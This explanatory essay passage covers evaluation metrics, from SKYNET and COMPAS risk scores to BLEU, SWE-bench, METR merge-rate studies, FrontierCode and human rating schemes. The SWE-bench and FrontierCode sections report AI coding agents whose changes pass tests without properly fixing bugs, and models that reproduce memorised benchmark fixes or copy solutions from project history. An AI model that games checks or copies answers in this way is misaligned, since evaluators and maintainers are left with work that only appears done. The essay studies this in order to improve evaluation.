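Precision shows the problem better, but it depends on the base rate, and nobody knew how many couriers there were. Suppose there were 1,000 courier selectors and the model found half of them. At the higher false-alarm rate, 500 of 99,500 flagged selectors would belong to couriers, a precision of 0.5%. At the lower rate, it would be 500 of 4,900, or 10%. If there were only 100 courier selectors, precision would be about 1% even at the lower rate. Accuracy doesn't help, because a program that flagged nobody would be right more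 than 99.99% of the time.

Whether 10% is good enough depends on how the results are used. It is more than 5,000 times better than picking selectors at random, and might be useful if analysts only looked more closely at each result, but it would be indefensible as grounds for punishing anyone.

The slides also show that which model looks better can depend on the measure. The table of results, which is easier to read in the ACLU's copy of the slides, *SKYNET*, includes the mean reciprocal rank. To calculate it, the analysts divided 1 by each known courier's position in the ranked list and averaged the results, so a higher value means that couriers appear nearer the top. The extra training data cut the false-alarm rate by more than 95%, but the mean reciprocal rank worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The number of selectors in the top 500 that the agency was already targeting rose from 5 to 21. The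 closing slide gives the new model's false-alarm rate next to a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which is closer to the old model's.

None of these numbers is very certain. The analysts estimated the false-alarm rates on 100,000 random selectors, which they assumed to be innocent, so 0.008% corresponds to eight false alarms. With a count that small, the true total for Pakistan could easily be half of 4,400 or nearly double. Among selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to a man who worked for Al Jazeera. The model gave high scores to people who travelled and used their phones like couriers, as a journalist may well do.

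### What AUC measures

A tool that ranks people has a different sensitivity and false-alarm rate at every threshold. Developers often summarise these rates in a single number, the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold and isn't affected by a change in the base rate alone.

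Its weakness is that it weights every part of the ranking equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are true positives, and an agency has the resources to act on 50.

- System X spreads the 100 positives evenly over its top 400 ranks. Of the 900 negatives, 600 rank below every positive, and the other 300 are mixed in with the positives. On average a positive outranks all of the 600 and half of the 300, so the AUC is 750/900, or about 0.83. The top 50 ranks contain about 12 positives.
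- System Y puts 45 positives in its top 50 and scatters the other 55 at random over the remaining ranks. The 45 outrank nearly all the negatives, while the 55 outrank only about half of them. The AUC is about 0.45 × 1.00 + 0.55 × 0.50, or 0.72. The top 50 ranks contain 45 positives.

System X has the higher AUC, but the agency would find almost four times as many positives with system Y. If the agency could act on about 220 people, it would find the same number with either system. At 400, it would find all 100 positives with system X and about 65 with system Y. An evaluator therefore needs to know the agency's capacity before choosing between them.

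Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, apply this criticism to COMPAS. They argue that AUC suits a choice between two people, such as two applicants for a job that has to be filled at once. But a judge has to decide whether each defendant's risk is high enough to justify action. They therefore prefer the precision among the k people with the highest scores, where k is the number of people who reoffend. In their example, 10 of 100 people reoffend and the AUC is 0.70, but only 2 of the 10 people with the highest scores reoffend.

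Krafft's *Qualitätsmaße algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme in der Kriminalprognostik* shows that the two measures can differ by as much as 0.75. The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, advertised AUC values of 0.68 to 0.71. Krafft calculated both measures from ProPublica's records of 11,777 people. About 53% of the top group committed a new offence of any kind, compared with a base rate of 36%. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.69, but only 20% of the top group committed a new violent offence.

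Precision is lower for violence partly because violence is rare. Violent reoffending had a base rate of about 8%, so a precision of 20% is more than twice what random selection would achieve, while the 53% for crime in general is only about one and a half times. These results therefore don't show that COMPAS ranks people worse for violence than for crime in general. But a judge who reads "high risk" and knows only that the AUC is about 0.7 could easily assume that most such defendants will be violent, when four out of five will not. Krafft and Zweig's choice of k is also debatable, because it assumes that a court flags as many people as will reoffend. A court that is especially worried about missing someone would flag more.

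Even a perfect ranking can come with misleading probabilities. Krafft imagines a tool that gives everyone who will reoffend a 10% risk and everyone else 9%. Its AUC is 1.00, but the stated risks are nearly useless to a judge. They are badly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often people with a given score reoffend. Precision among the top k would not reveal the fault either. A tool whose users read its scores as probabilities needs a separate check of calibration.

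### The COMPAS dispute and the conflict between fairness measures

ProPublica's main charge was that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and White defendants. The following figures come from its counts.

| What is compared | Among whom | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Share flagged (false-alarm rate) | People who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% |
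| Share not flagged | People who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share who reoffended (precision) | People COMPAS flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to receive a medium or high score, and among those who did reoffend, White defendants were more likely to receive a low one. Northpointe replied that the proper test was predictive parity, which requires equal precision in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirms that COMPAS approximately passes that test. ProPublica answered that this was the viewpoint of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

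Both sides had their figures broadly right, and Chouldechova showed why both findings could hold at once. Let p be a group's base rate and N its size. The group then has pN people who reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-alarm rate:

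FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If base rates differ between two groups, a tool with equal precision in both cannot also have the same false-alarm rate and the same sensitivity in both, unless it makes no false alarms or finds nobody. Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.6 in two groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The false-alarm rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 in the group with the higher base rate and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 in the other. A developer could make these rates equal by lowering sensitivity in the group with the higher base rate to about 0.26, but the tool would then miss nearly three quarters of the people in that group who reoffend.

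Zweig and Krafft illustrate the conflict with a group of 105 "blue" people and a group of 135 "yellow" people, each with 45 people who reoffend. The developer wants a high-risk label to mean the same for both colours, and so adds people to the high-risk class in batches of five who reoffend and one who does not. To make a low-risk label mean the same too, the developer stops adding batches from each group when about 22% of the people left in it are people who reoffend. This takes six batches of blue people but only four of yellow people. The high-risk class therefore wrongly includes 6 of the 60 blue people who do not reoffend (10%), but only 4 of the 90 yellow people (4%). It also includes 30 of the 45 blue people who reoffend, but only 20 of the 45 yellow people. Both differences that ProPublica found appear here, although the developer applied the same rule to both colours.

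Chouldechova describes the differences in COMPAS's error rates as a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates. Under those conditions, the formula implies that error rates must differ, but not by how much. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for White defendants, and the false-alarm rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants. In the formula, that ratio is the product of 1.63 for base rates, 1.38 for sensitivity and 0.85 for precision. Base rates were the largest factor, but a different tool or threshold could have produced a larger or smaller gap.

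The base rates are themselves open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its data set raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affects the false-alarm and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But with the same error rates and the corrected base rate, overall precision would be about 52% instead of 61%. A new arrest is also only a proxy for a new crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and equal precision at predicting arrests would not mean equal precision at predicting crimes.

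Since a tool usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure, somebody has to choose among them. In *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz (2021) argue that this choice needs a moral rather than a technical justification. They show that the measures differ mainly in which people they compare. In their example of bank loans, one measure compares approval rates for all women and all men, another compares approval rates only for the women and men who would repay, and a third compares repayment rates for the women and men whose loans were approved.

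Each comparison suits a different view of what is unfair. Requiring equal approval rates for all women and all men makes sense if an unjust society caused the differences between applicants, but Hertweck and Heitz cite a medical example in which enforcing equal rates could harm the group it was meant to help. Comparing only women and men with similar credit histories would be unfair if bank clerks had given men more time to repay, because a woman with the same record would then be the safer borrower.

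The choice of measure also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence. If the label added one year, then at ProPublica's false-alarm rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who would not reoffend. When a tool instead directs high-risk people to support, a false alarm does less harm to the person flagged, and a difference between groups in missed cases may be the greater injustice.

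### Weighing errors by their cost

One principled way to choose a measure is to decide how bad each kind of error is and add up the harm. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, recommend considering net benefit, a measure already popular in clinical prediction. It puts the good a system does and the harm it causes on one scale, to show whether acting on its predictions would do more good than harm. If missing one true case is as bad as raising r false alarms, then

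net benefit = (true positives − false positives / r) / number of people

The ratio r also determines the best threshold for a well-calibrated tool. Acting is worthwhile when a person's risk is above 1/(1 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with r = 9 it is 10%.

COMPAS shows both the value and the dangers of this approach. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing someone who reoffends is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The table uses the lowest estimate, 2.6, and gives the net benefit per 1,000 defendants. The right-hand column assumes that COMPAS's error rates stay the same when the base rate is corrected.

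| Policy | Base rate 45.1% (ProPublica) | Base rate 36.2% (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag scores of 5 or more | 214 | 147 |
| Flag everyone | 239 | 117 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |

With ProPublica's base rate and a cost ratio of 2.6, a court would do better to flag every defendant than to use COMPAS at this threshold, because that ratio justifies action at any risk above 28% and the average defendant's risk is well above that. With the corrected base rate, COMPAS is better at a ratio of 2.6, but flagging everyone is better at a ratio of 15. AUC would not have shown this because it includes neither a cost ratio nor a comparison with treating everyone alike.

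Few people would accept detaining every defendant, whatever the calculation shows. One response is that the cost estimates greatly understate the harm of jailing someone on a false alarm. Another is that some harms should not be traded against each other, because a person has a right not to be jailed for what others with similar records have done. Net benefit cannot settle that disagreement, though using it requires the people who set r to state their view openly. It is also a total for the whole population, so two policies can have the same net benefit even if nearly all of one policy's false alarms fall on a single group.

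The calculation also assumes that acting on a true positive does some good. This may be reasonable in medicine if an effective treatment exists, but training courses like those in the Austrian employment example may not help.

### Metrics Reloaded: choosing by questionnaire

A complex task involves many decisions besides setting a cost ratio, and developers may not know what they all are. Metrics Reloaded is meant to guide them through these decisions in medical and biological image analysis. A consortium of 73 experts developed it between 2020 and 2022 through workshops and repeated surveys.

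The user first answers questions about what the application needs, what the structures in the images look like, how common each class is and how reliable the ground truth is. Maier-Hein and colleagues call the result a "problem fingerprint". The user then follows a flowchart from the answers to a set of metrics, with warnings about common mistakes. Users must base their answers on the medical or biological problem, not on the algorithm. For example, developers could use the same neural network for radiotherapy planning and for tracking cells over time, but they should use different metrics, because radiotherapy planning requires exact tumour outlines, whereas tracking may only require the cells' centres.

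For tasks that assign a label to a whole image, the framework always recommends a measure that covers many thresholds, with AUC as the default. It adds metrics based on counts of right and wrong decisions if there is a rule for turning scores into decisions, and a calibration measure if users need reliable probabilities. Using AUC and a count-based measure together would help in comparing systems X and Y above. System X has the higher AUC, but system Y would score higher on a count-based measure calculated for the 50 people the agency can act on.

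The questionnaire also catches errors in how developers frame a problem. A common metric for outlining structures is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and three small ones of 10 pixels each. A system that outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses the other three still gets a Dice score of 2,000/2,030, or 0.99. If the doctor needs to find every tumour, the framework directs the developer to metrics for detecting objects instead.

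The paper acknowledges that no method exists for showing quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another. The framework is instead supported by expert agreement, public feedback and trials on a range of cases. More than 75% of the experts who voted supported each part of the flowchart, and no more than 7% disagreed with any part. This much agreement makes obvious mistakes unlikely, but it doesn't rule out mistaken habits that the experts share.

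Later assessments of Metrics Reloaded are favourable but do not test whether developers who use it build better systems. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports that participants in an interdisciplinary workshop considered the framework an important step towards a standard way of evaluating medical AI. There is also little sign of rapid change in practice. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) found that accuracy was still the most frequently reported metric in classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a major medical imaging conference, though the conference took place only a year after the framework first appeared.

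In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) identify a clearer limit of Metrics Reloaded, which several of them also worked on. It was designed for still images, while AI for surgery often has to analyse video. A system that labels the phases of an operation may flicker between the right phase and a wrong one from frame to frame, yet have higher accuracy than a steadier system. Averaging over all frames can also hide poor performance in the hardest part of the operation. Reinke and colleagues therefore drew up a new catalogue of pitfalls for surgical video with 92 experts.

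They also describe software that helps doctors find polyps in the bowel. It had improved detection metrics in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in community practice it did not help doctors find more clinically important growths. It led to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures. A questionnaire can help developers choose a suitable detection measure, but they need a trial like this one to find out whether better detection helps patients.

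## Scoring open-ended outputs with reference answers and tests

An evaluator can check a risk score against a recorded outcome, such as whether the police arrested the defendant again. But a translation, bug fix or meeting summary can take many acceptable forms, so counting exact matches with one of them would mark most good work as wrong. Two common methods avoid this problem without requiring a person to read every output. Evaluators can measure how closely an output resembles a reference answer that a person wrote earlier. If the output is code, they can also run it and see whether it does what it should.

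### How BLEU scores a translation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002, and it became the usual measure of machine translation for many years. It counts how many short runs of words in a system's translation also occur in the reference translation.

1. For each length n from 1 to 4, list every run of n consecutive words in the system's translation.
2. Find the share of these runs that also occur in the reference, and call it pₙ. A run earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. If the reference contains "the" twice, a translation consisting of "the" seven times gets 2/7 for single words, not 7/7.
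3. Multiply the four shares together and take the fourth root.
4. Multiply the result by a brevity penalty, BP. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was sure of.

The whole formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "the patient should stop taking the tablets", and a system produces "the patient should not stop taking the tablets".

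| Length of run | Runs in the translation | Runs also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 (all but "not") | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 3/6 |
| 4 words | 5 | 1 ("stop taking the tablets") | 1/5 |

The four shares multiply to 1/16, and the fourth root of 1/16 is 0.5. The translation is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty and the score is 0.5. If the system had written "now" instead of "not", the sentence would have been harmless but the score would have been the same. The truncated but safer "the patient should stop" matches part of the reference exactly, but the brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.47.

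A correct paraphrase can score much lower. "The patient needs to come off the tablets" shares four of its eight words and two of its seven adjacent word pairs with the reference, but no three-word sequence, so p₃ is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

These examples are a little unfair to BLEU, which its designers meant for whole test sets. Evaluators add up the matches over thousands of sentences before calculating the shares, so a share of zero is rare. They can also supply several references to allow for different wordings. But pooling doesn't help with the missing or added "not", because reversing one medical instruction in every thousand sentences barely lowers a system's score.

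Around 2020, researchers began to replace word matching with learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They compare the system's translation with a reference, and in COMET's case with the original sentence too, and predict the rating a person would give. A learned metric can treat "come off the tablets" as equivalent to "stop taking the tablets", and some versions need no reference. But developers can't trace its score to particular words, as they can with BLEU. It may also be unreliable for languages or mistakes that were rare in its training ratings, so developers have to check it against human ratings.

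### What a passing test shows

Code is easier to score than translation because a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI coding agents, consists of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that each problem starts from a bug report and the change that fixed the bug. The agent, a model with tools for reading and editing files, receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

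The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set passed on the old code and should still pass, so a failure shows that the change broke something. If any test in either set fails, the problem counts as unsolved.

Two programs with no lines in common can pass the same tests, so tests avoid the problem BLEU has with paraphrases. But passing shows only that the code gave the expected results for the inputs someone thought to test. The two conditions for a correctly sorted list apply to every possible output, whereas the tests in a real project cover only a sample of cases.

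Tests can therefore accept bad work when they leave something out. For example, a project may contain the same bug in two places, and an agent that fixes only one will pass if no test checks the other. Tests can also reject good work when they require something the agent could not have known. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem in which the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a second problem, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together. The bug report describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

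### Passing the tests and getting merged

Most unit tests also don't measure qualities that matter to a project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project's code and have to look after it afterwards. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has compared maintainers' standards with test results in two studies.

In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

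| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

The right-hand column covers only four changes, so 25% represents one change, but apart from the first row, passing the tests made little visible difference to the faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing change fit to merge, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task. This estimate is rough, and the people who made it had not written the original code. The two projects also have stricter documentation and testing standards than much other software.

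In the second study, which METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes, and METR did not tell them which changes were human-written. The original maintainers had merged all 47 years earlier, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them.

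METR treats that 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%. Merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. The models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks, and the maintainers would have merged their work on a little over 20%, or about a third after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good AI work as often as they rejected these human changes. This assumption is hard to check, but without the adjustment, disagreements among maintainers would count against the models.

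Besides untidy code, maintainers rejected changes that broke other code and some that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed without properly fixing the bug. Maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from 3.7 Sonnet, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

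The choice of measure also strongly affects forecasts. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests scored its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, and METR had to extrapolate.

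METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of producing mergeable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor normally gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. However, it asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. In the 2025 study, all four changes that passed had too few tests of their own. The 24-point gap comes from models released no later than September 2025, so it may not apply to the models of late 2026.

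### When the benchmark itself is wrong

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. This assumption had some support, because when maintainers reviewed failed attempts on 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one. But the sample was small, and OpenAI found a bigger problem when it looked where failures were concentrated.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that did not matter, such as the name `get_annotation`, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other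 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, were faulty. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% were faulty.

The second problem was contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the questions and answers. All the projects and their fixes are public. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its correct fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced it in version 4.1.

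The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the bug report doesn't give, an agent that reasons well from the report will probably fail, while one that has memorized the original fix will pass. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Scores kept rising, and in June R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 95.5%, which leaves about 23 problems unsolved. The model must have passed roughly 60 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Stronger models may be better at guessing what a hidden test requires, but memorization is also an obvious explanation.

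OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the problems broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. This audit also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, and the AI-assisted review judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%.

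OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Pro, since its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, according to R&D World's table. But The Decoder notes that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

OpenAI attributes the faults in both benchmarks to the original purpose of their tests. Programmers wrote each project's tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers, and did not intend them to define what every acceptable solution must do.

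### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build a benchmark around maintainers' decisions to accept or refuse a code change (Lu, Pan et al., *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Each task has a list of criteria, including "blockers" that a change must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

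Several of the checks address the errors described above. One uses a language model to adapt the reference tests to the names the agent chose before the tests run, so that a good solution isn't rejected over a name. Another runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes both before and after a fix has not detected the bug. A third limits which files the agent may edit and how much it may change. A language model also grades qualities such as readability against written instructions.

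Some blockers are strict. In one task the agent must create a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see no difference, but if somebody later changed where the helper sends its text, the first line would go to the new destination and the rest would still go to the error output. The maintainer made this a blocker, though another maintainer might have merged the change and fixed it later.

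Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding flaws in the merged versions. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives scores for two newer models as of November 9.

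| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Fable's 49.1% is an average of partial marks, not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. Because no change can score more than 100%, the share that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. Fable also ran at its second-highest effort level, while Carbon ran at a medium one. More effort doesn't always help. Franzen reports that Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

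Cognition also has a conflict of interest, because SWE-2 is its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised the 50.0% figure in September. On the new version, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. It may have been better suited to the old tasks than to coding in general, or the larger tasks may have been too hard for it. Cognition published this result even though it made its own model look worse. However, outsiders cannot check the tasks, because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. Cognition's headline claim about accuracy is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues use 81% in one place for the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions and in another for the reduction in all grading errors.

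A merge doesn't prove that code is good, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code. FrontierCode checks agents' own tests for this fault. Some maintainers may have barely reviewed the changes they merged. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of the performance changes proposed by agents and 65% of those proposed by humans, but the median merged agent change was accepted after 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes. A benchmark that predicted such decisions perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. FrontierCode avoids some of this by asking maintainers to write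 down their standards in advance, which takes 40 hours a task.

### Where automatic scores are good enough

Tests cost very little by comparison. Once somebody has written them, a developer can run them on every new version of a system within minutes, without paying anyone to review the results. BLEU costs even less. Low cost matters most during development, when a team may want to compare hundreds of versions and couldn't ask four maintainers to review them all.

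Automatic scores are also repeatable. The same translation always gets the same BLEU score against the same references, and a well-built test gives the same result on the same code. However, OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail just because of the Python version or operating system. By contrast, METR's human reviewers rejected almost a third of the changes that earlier maintainers had accepted.

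The more of the target quality the tests cover, the more a passing result can be trusted. A task that Cognition quotes from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, comes close to the ideal. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The original library supplies the right answer for any input, so hidden tests can compare the two programs on many kinds of network, including empty ones. A second set of tests requires the replacement to be at least 5,000 times faster. Together, the tests cover most of what matters to someone who only wants the same answers sooner, but a maintainer who has to add features later would still want to read the code.

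## Human ratings, rubrics and model judges

A maintainer who reads a code change can notice faults that no test covers, and translators and doctors can do the same for translations and medical advice. For many outputs, a quality measure therefore has to start from a person's judgement. Evaluators can collect that judgement as a score, a list of errors, a choice between two answers or a completed checklist of written criteria, and the format can change which system ranks highest. Evaluators increasingly use a language model instead of a person because it costs much less.

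### Marks and lists of errors

The simplest way to use human raters is to ask them for a score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked crowdworkers and professional translators to rate ten sets of English-to-German translations, three by humans and seven by machines, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Raters saw each passage beside the original and could scroll through the rest of the document. The crowdworkers' average scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The crowdworkers also ranked a deliberately free human translation below two of the seven machine translations, whereas the professionals ranked it above all of them.

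A rater who gives a mark of 4 doesn't record what they disliked. Freitag and colleagues therefore also used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a framework for recording individual errors. A professional translator highlights the errors in a passage, or the five worst if there are more than five, and gives each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Each error adds penalty points according to fixed weights, so a lower score is better. The passage's final score is the average across its raters.

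| Kind of error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to pick out single errors | 25 |
| Major: a real error of translation or grammar | 5 |
| Minor: a small imperfection | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of taste | 0 |

The earlier example of the tablets shows the advantage over BLEU, which scored "The patient should not stop taking the tablets" above the paraphrase "the patient needs to come off the tablets". A rater would give the first sentence 5 penalty points for one major error, because it dangerously reverses the original instruction, and would give the paraphrase none.

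But a translation also loses 5 points for five slightly awkward phrases. Some versions of MQM have a "critical" level for the worst errors, which Freitag and colleagues dropped because its definition often depends on the setting. A hospital would probably want to restore it. The researchers chose the weight of 5 for a major error by trying weights from 1 to 10 and keeping the one that best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart. The weight does not measure how much readers mind a mistranslation compared with an awkward phrase.

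Raters also differ in strictness. In the Chinese-to-English half of the study, the strictest of six professionals gave an average of 6.27 points and the most lenient 3.50, while the averages of the eight machine systems lay between 5.03 and 5.85. A system graded only by the strictest rater would probably have come last whatever its quality. To avoid this, each rater graded all ten versions of the same documents. A dependable ranking still required about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

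Even trained annotators often mark different errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared independent MQM annotations of the same passages using the F1 score, which is 0 when two people's marks never overlap and 1 when they match fully. The score was 0.51 for errors of any kind and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement on minor errors matters more as systems improve, because minor errors then account for most of the difference between systems. The researchers also suggest that calculating a score from error counts adds to the disagreement. In a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA), people mark errors and their severity but choose the overall score themselves.

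### Votes between two answers

Evaluators can avoid weights by asking which of two outputs is better. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written browser games, a participant plays two games that different systems built for the same task, then votes on which is better. The site randomises the order and hides the systems' names until it has stored the vote. A participant can also choose "tie" or "both bad", and either counts as half a win for each system.

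The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The odds that A wins are therefore e^(a − b) to 1. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 votes, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C in 60 of 90, which is odds of 2 to 1. If C's strength is set to 0, B's is ln 2, or 0.69, and A's is ln 6, or 1.79. The model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

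Leaderboards usually scale scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A is 191 points above B, and B is 120 points above C. People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess rating system. But *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that LMArena, the best-known public ranking of language models, fits the Bradley–Terry model and takes only its range of scores from Elo. Elo ratings give recent games more weight, which suits players who improve, but a model on a leaderboard is supposed to stay the same.

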